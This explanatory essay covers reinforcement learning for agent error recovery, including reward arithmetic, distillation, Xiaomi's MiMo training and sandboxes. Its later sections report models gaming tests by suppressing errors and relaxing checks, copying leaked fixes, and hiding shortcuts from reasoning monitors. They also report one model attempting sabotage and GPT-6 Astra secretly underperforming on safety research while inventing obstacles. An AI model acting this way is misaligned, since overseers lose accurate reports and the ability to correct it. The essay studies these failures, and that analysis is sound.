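Three of the eight attempts passed, so the average reward is 0.375. Every action in a successful attempt gets +0.625, and every action in a failed one gets −0.375. One successful attempt made the wrong edit and then recovered, so the edit gets +0.625 there too. But the same edit appears in the five failed attempts, so its total is 0.625 − 5 × 0.375 = −1.25. Training therefore discourages the edit while encouraging the agent to undo it. The next table gives these totals for other possible groups.

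| Avoid the mistake | Recover | Fail | Total for the wrong edit | Total for undoing it | Total for carrying on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | −1.25 | +0.625 | −1.875 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | −1.5 | – | −1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 7 | 0 | +0.875 | −0.875 |
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

If two of the eight attempts avoid the mistake and none of the other six recovers, the agent learns to go to the right file but has no example of what to do after a wrong edit. If all eight make the mistake and one recovers, the group is ideal for learning recovery. The credit for the wrong edit sums to zero because every attempt made it, and nearly all the credit goes to what the successful attempt did differently afterwards.

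Xiaomi's system discards groups in which every attempt fails or every attempt passes, because their advantages are all zero, so the three recoveries in the last row do not contribute to training.

In DAgger, an expert would have labeled the state after each wrong edit with "undo this", whether or not any attempt recovered. If the five failed attempts in the first row each continued for 20 turns after the wrong edit, the expert could have labeled 100 states that the agent reached after its mistakes. Reinforcement learning uses those turns only as examples of what not to do.

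### When no attempt recovers

Everything thus depends on how often the learner recovers by chance. Suppose every attempt makes the mistake, and each then recovers with probability r. The chance that at least one of n attempts recovers is

1 − (1 − r)^n.

| Chance of recovery, r | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% |

If an agent recovers one time in ten, a group of its attempts will often include a recovery it can learn from, and its recovery rate should then rise further. If it recovers one time in a thousand, nearly every group will contain only failures, and it will learn nothing from them. This is a plausible explanation for the finding in *Muse Glimmer 30B* that distillation makes later reinforcement learning work better. If a teacher's scores raise the recovery rate from 1% to 10%, the share of eight-attempt groups with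 at least one recovery rises about sevenfold.

It was also uncertain whether reinforcement learning does more than help a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find. In the Qwen3 comparison on mathematics, it raised average accuracy but not the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a more favorable result for agents. Trained models stayed ahead of their original versions as the number of attempts grew, with three reinforcement learning algorithms and models from several families. The experiments mainly used models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the measure doesn't separate better recovery from fewer mistakes. But the result suggests that practice over many turns can produce solutions the original model almost never reaches.

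Reinforcement learning also has an advantage over an expert's labels, because the reward depends on whether the learner itself can finish the task from where it is. An expert might recommend an elegant repair that the learner can't complete. If undoing everything and starting again works better for this learner, its successful attempts will include that more often, and training will reinforce it without anyone having to know beforehand which recovery is best.

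### Giving the reward more detail

Xiaomi has added several features to the basic reward, and some of them should affect recovery. For coding tasks that the model usually solves, an agent studies earlier attempts and writes criteria for the quality of the solution and for the way the model worked. The reward for an attempt becomes

R = (test result) × (solution score) × (behavior score).

An attempt that passes with scores of 0.9 and 0.6 gets 0.54, while one with scores of 0.9 and 0.9 gets 0.81. So a group in which every attempt passes can still provide a signal. The behavior score rewards habits an agent needs in order to notice that something has gone wrong, such as gathering evidence and checking the effects of a change.

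Separate rules detect errors such as malformed tool calls. Training ignores those calls in successful runs and penalizes them more heavily than other actions in failed runs. This resembles the masking that kept Lauffer and colleagues' student from imitating its own useless turns, but it works only for errors that a rule can recognize, so it would miss an incorrect edit that is still valid code.

Other features of training may discourage recovery. Xiaomi reduces the reward for successful attempts that are much longer than others at the same task, and an attempt that includes a mistake and its repair will usually be longer. In the first group above, suppose the two direct solutions take 40,000 tokens each and the recovery takes 70,000. If the penalty reduces the recovery's reward from 1 to 0.75, its advantage falls from 0.625 to about 0.41, and the direct solutions' advantage rises to about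 0.66. Training still reinforces the recovery, but less. The penalty applies only when enough attempts in the group succeed, so it doesn't discourage long attempts at tasks the model can barely do.

The system can also stop an attempt as soon as a rule detects a problem, such as repetition, and give that attempt no reward. Stopping attempts for repetition would teach the model to avoid loops but give it no practice at getting out of them.

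### Evidence on how well current agents recover

The length of the tasks that agents can finish is indirect evidence about their recovery training. The leading agents of late 2026 often finish tasks that would take a person a day or more, while in METR's tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed tasks that would take a person about an hour. Alibaba Cloud describes Qwen3.7-Max making thousands of tool calls in sessions lasting several hours, and says the model can finish projects that would take a specialized team one to two weeks.

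If each call in a run of 3,000 tool calls independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining the run, only 5% of runs would succeed. For half of them to succeed, the chance would have to be about one in 4,300. An agent that made a potentially ruinous mistake once in every 100 calls would have to repair about 98% of those mistakes to succeed that often. Agents that complete such runs must therefore make very few serious mistakes or repair nearly all of them, but we can't tell which from task length alone.

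In Xiaomi's October 2026 comparison of models, scores depended heavily on the test. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which agents solve problems through a command line, Claude Opus 5 scored 89.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8. On the newer Terminal-Bench 4.0, they scored 49.0 and 39.9, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 34.9. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. A low score has many possible causes besides poor recovery, such as missing knowledge or too little time.

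Tests that plant an error isolate recovery better. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, wrong drafts misled the strongest models much less than the smaller ones. But those tests used short mathematics problems, where the model could discard the draft and start again. An agent that has already changed a codebase often can't start again so easily.

The most informative experiments on agents replay real failures. When He and colleagues did this with a household agent, it rarely recovered alone, but a little help was usually enough. The agent had 8 billion parameters and far less practice than a commercial model. Similar replays with a leading agent would show whether hundreds of thousands of practice runs have taught it to recover without help.

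Zhao's analysis of METR's data did not settle whether frontier agents become more likely to fail as a task goes on. If errors still compound in the best agents, the effect is too small or too variable to establish from these data.

Agents might also learn to recover only in the conditions they trained in. An agent runs inside a *harness*, the program that supplies its tools and manages its history, so changing the harness changes what the model reads at every turn. Xiaomi trained MiMo with several simple harnesses and tested it with three others, including those of Codex and Claude Code. Average success on DeepSWE in the three unfamiliar harnesses rose from about 50% to 66%, and the gap between them and the familiar ones narrowed. The improvement would not have carried over this well if recovery depended on one exact format.

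### Projects that last for months

A reward at the end of a long run gives very little information. A MiMo attempt averages well over 100,000 tokens and produces one test result. If each attempt lasted three months, a group of 16 would take four years of combined running time. If each also had a 2% chance of success, 72% of groups would contain only failures, and the model would learn nothing from them.

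The model would also have changed by the time the result arrived. Xiaomi limits how many updates old a run's data can be, because text from a much older version of the model no longer shows what the current version would do. The longest training exercises reported for GLM-5.3 lasted days, far longer than the dozens of turns in most academic experiments but shorter than a project that takes people months.

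Developers can divide a long project into parts and test each one separately. The agent then learns to repair mistakes that cause a failure within that part, but it gets no penalty for mistakes that only cause trouble later. Xiaomi found examples of this in models it trained without its additional grader. To pass more tests, the models increasingly suppressed error messages, relaxed validation checks and added code for situations that might never occur. These patches could pass, but they made the software harder to maintain. Tests at the end of the original run don't measure the extra work this may create for a programmer who works on the code a year later.

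With the additional grader, which ranks successful patches by quality, the models produced smaller and more precise changes. The reward for a patch then accounts for some of the problems it may cause later, as far as the grader can predict them.

### Actions that no one can undo

An agent learns to recover from mistakes by making them, so developers have to give it a safe place to practice. Xiaomi builds local imitations of commercial software and runs each attempt in a sandbox, an isolated environment that engineers can reset. If a model deletes a customer database there, it does no harm, and the next attempt starts with the database intact.

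Outside the sandbox, some actions can't be undone, like the fall in Swamy and colleagues' cliff example, so the agent has to learn not to take them. The agent can learn this from the reward only if someone anticipated the damage. Xiaomi includes checks for unintended changes to unrelated files and databases, so an attempt that completes its task but damages something else can lose credit. A simulated email program can likewise record that the agent sent a message to the wrong person, but it can't reproduce what that person does with the message.

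How often an agent makes mistakes in training can also be misleading. An agent that destroys something once in 10,000 runs would do so about 75 times in 750,000 practice runs, but those 75 runs might be spread over many kinds of damage, each possibly too rare for training to have much effect on it.

### Tasks that no one can check

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The Missing Quadrant in Responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that changes in people and organizations will matter more to how quickly AI has effects. Their point about verifiable tasks fits what developers report about training. Tests take few resources to run and give the same result each time, so developers can run hundreds of thousands of attempts at coding tasks. There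 is no comparable test for a business strategy or a historical argument.

The boundary between the two kinds of task is not fixed. Xiaomi uses models to judge the appearance of websites, games and slides, partly by comparing several attempts at the same request. Design made up 13% of its reinforcement learning tasks, and scores on its own visual coding test rose during training. Model judges also evaluate parts of such work, so the rise may partly reflect learning to produce what such judges rate highly.

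For tasks without a reliable reward, Xiaomi uses on-policy distillation from teachers that learned from demonstrations. Recovery is especially hard to teach for these tasks because the teachers may have had little training on the histories that arise after a student has made several mistakes. Xiaomi therefore starts each of the student's attempts partway through a recorded demonstration, lets the student write only the next turn, and has the teacher score that turn.

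This keeps the teacher in states it knows, but it also removes most of the recovery training. The student learns to continue from a competent history, as in behavior cloning, except that it writes the new turn itself. It gets no practice with turn 30 of a run that it started to spoil at turn 5. In coding, by contrast, tests can check the outcome of a run however strange its history.

### Learners without a better expert

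DAgger and distillation both need a teacher that can show the learner what to do in the states it reaches, and the world's strongest model may have no such teacher. Merging several specialist models into one student partly solves this problem. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a student that matched or exceeded the strongest of its teachers in most domains. The teachers had acquired their skills largely through reinforcement learning, and distillation passed those skills on. Distillation can combine several teachers' recovery skills, but new ones have to come from another kind of training.

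Reinforcement learning can supply them because it needs only a check on the result, and results are often easier to check than to produce. For example, a computer can verify every step of a mathematical proof that no person could find. Recovery can exceed human ability in the same way, because the tests still pass if an agent recovers from a failed attempt in a way no programmer would have considered.

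Training then requires a sound check rather than a better expert. A stronger learner finds more ways to pass a flawed check. Before training, Xiaomi had an agent search its coding environments for such flaws, repaired those the agent found, and repeated the process until the agent found no more. The search uncovered many exploits that the company had not seen during training. Xiaomi continued to inspect runs afterwards in case an improving model discovered shortcuts that the search had missed.

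### Failures of skill and failures of values

Nate Soares, in *A Central AI Alignment Problem* (2022), argues that an AI system's abilities are likely to carry over to new situations better than its good conduct. One reason is that mistakes caused by false beliefs tend to get corrected. If an agent has a false belief about a codebase, it writes a patch that doesn't work, and it can see from the failure that something is wrong. An agent with the wrong goal gets no such correction, because its plans can still succeed. Soares compares this with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced minds that use their intelligence for many other purposes.

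In imitation learning terms, a test failure is a label that is generated automatically in any state the learner reaches. It can show that the agent edited the wrong file, but not that it should have declined the task or told the user about a problem. More practice in recovering from failed tests would make the agent more capable without affecting whether it declines tasks or reports problems when it should.

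Developers can also grade a model's conduct on the learner's own states, by giving no reward to a run that cheated even if its tests passed. When Xiaomi's grader confirms that a solution came from a leaked or outside source, the system resets the reward to zero and recalculates the group's advantages. In the eight-attempt example, if the two direct solutions had copied a published fix, the recovery would be the only success left, and its advantage would rise from 0.625 to 0.875. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of runs throughout Xiaomi's final training.

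That figure includes only the cheating that the grader confirmed. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned in November 2026 that models are learning to game their grading. Forbes Australia reported from the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he worries training rewards high scores instead of help to people, and that he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. If he is right about the training, grading a model's conduct could make it behave better, or could make its misconduct harder to find.

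Google's account of Gemini 4 Argon includes an example of the second effect. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Covariate shift can also affect a model's conduct. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it in real coding environments where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways, including attempting sabotage. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts restored good behavior in chat, but the misbehavior continued when the model worked as an agent. More varied safety training was one measure that helped. This supports the reply to Soares, provided people grade conduct in the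 situations where the agent will act, just as DAgger's expert must label the states the learner reaches.

GPT-6 Astra shows how hard this condition can be to meet. The model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and OpenAI staff saw it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had essentially no gap. GPT-6 Astra's gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage that gives agents most of their practice on their own states, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

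The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and OpenAI accepts that openly refusing would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. The clearest fault was therefore that the model hid that it was holding back. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this, so a grader that relied on them would have treated many of these runs as honest failures. OpenAI detected the problem by comparing average results on matched tasks. Such a comparison can show that a model is holding back, but not in which runs, and training can't correct those runs unless they are identified.
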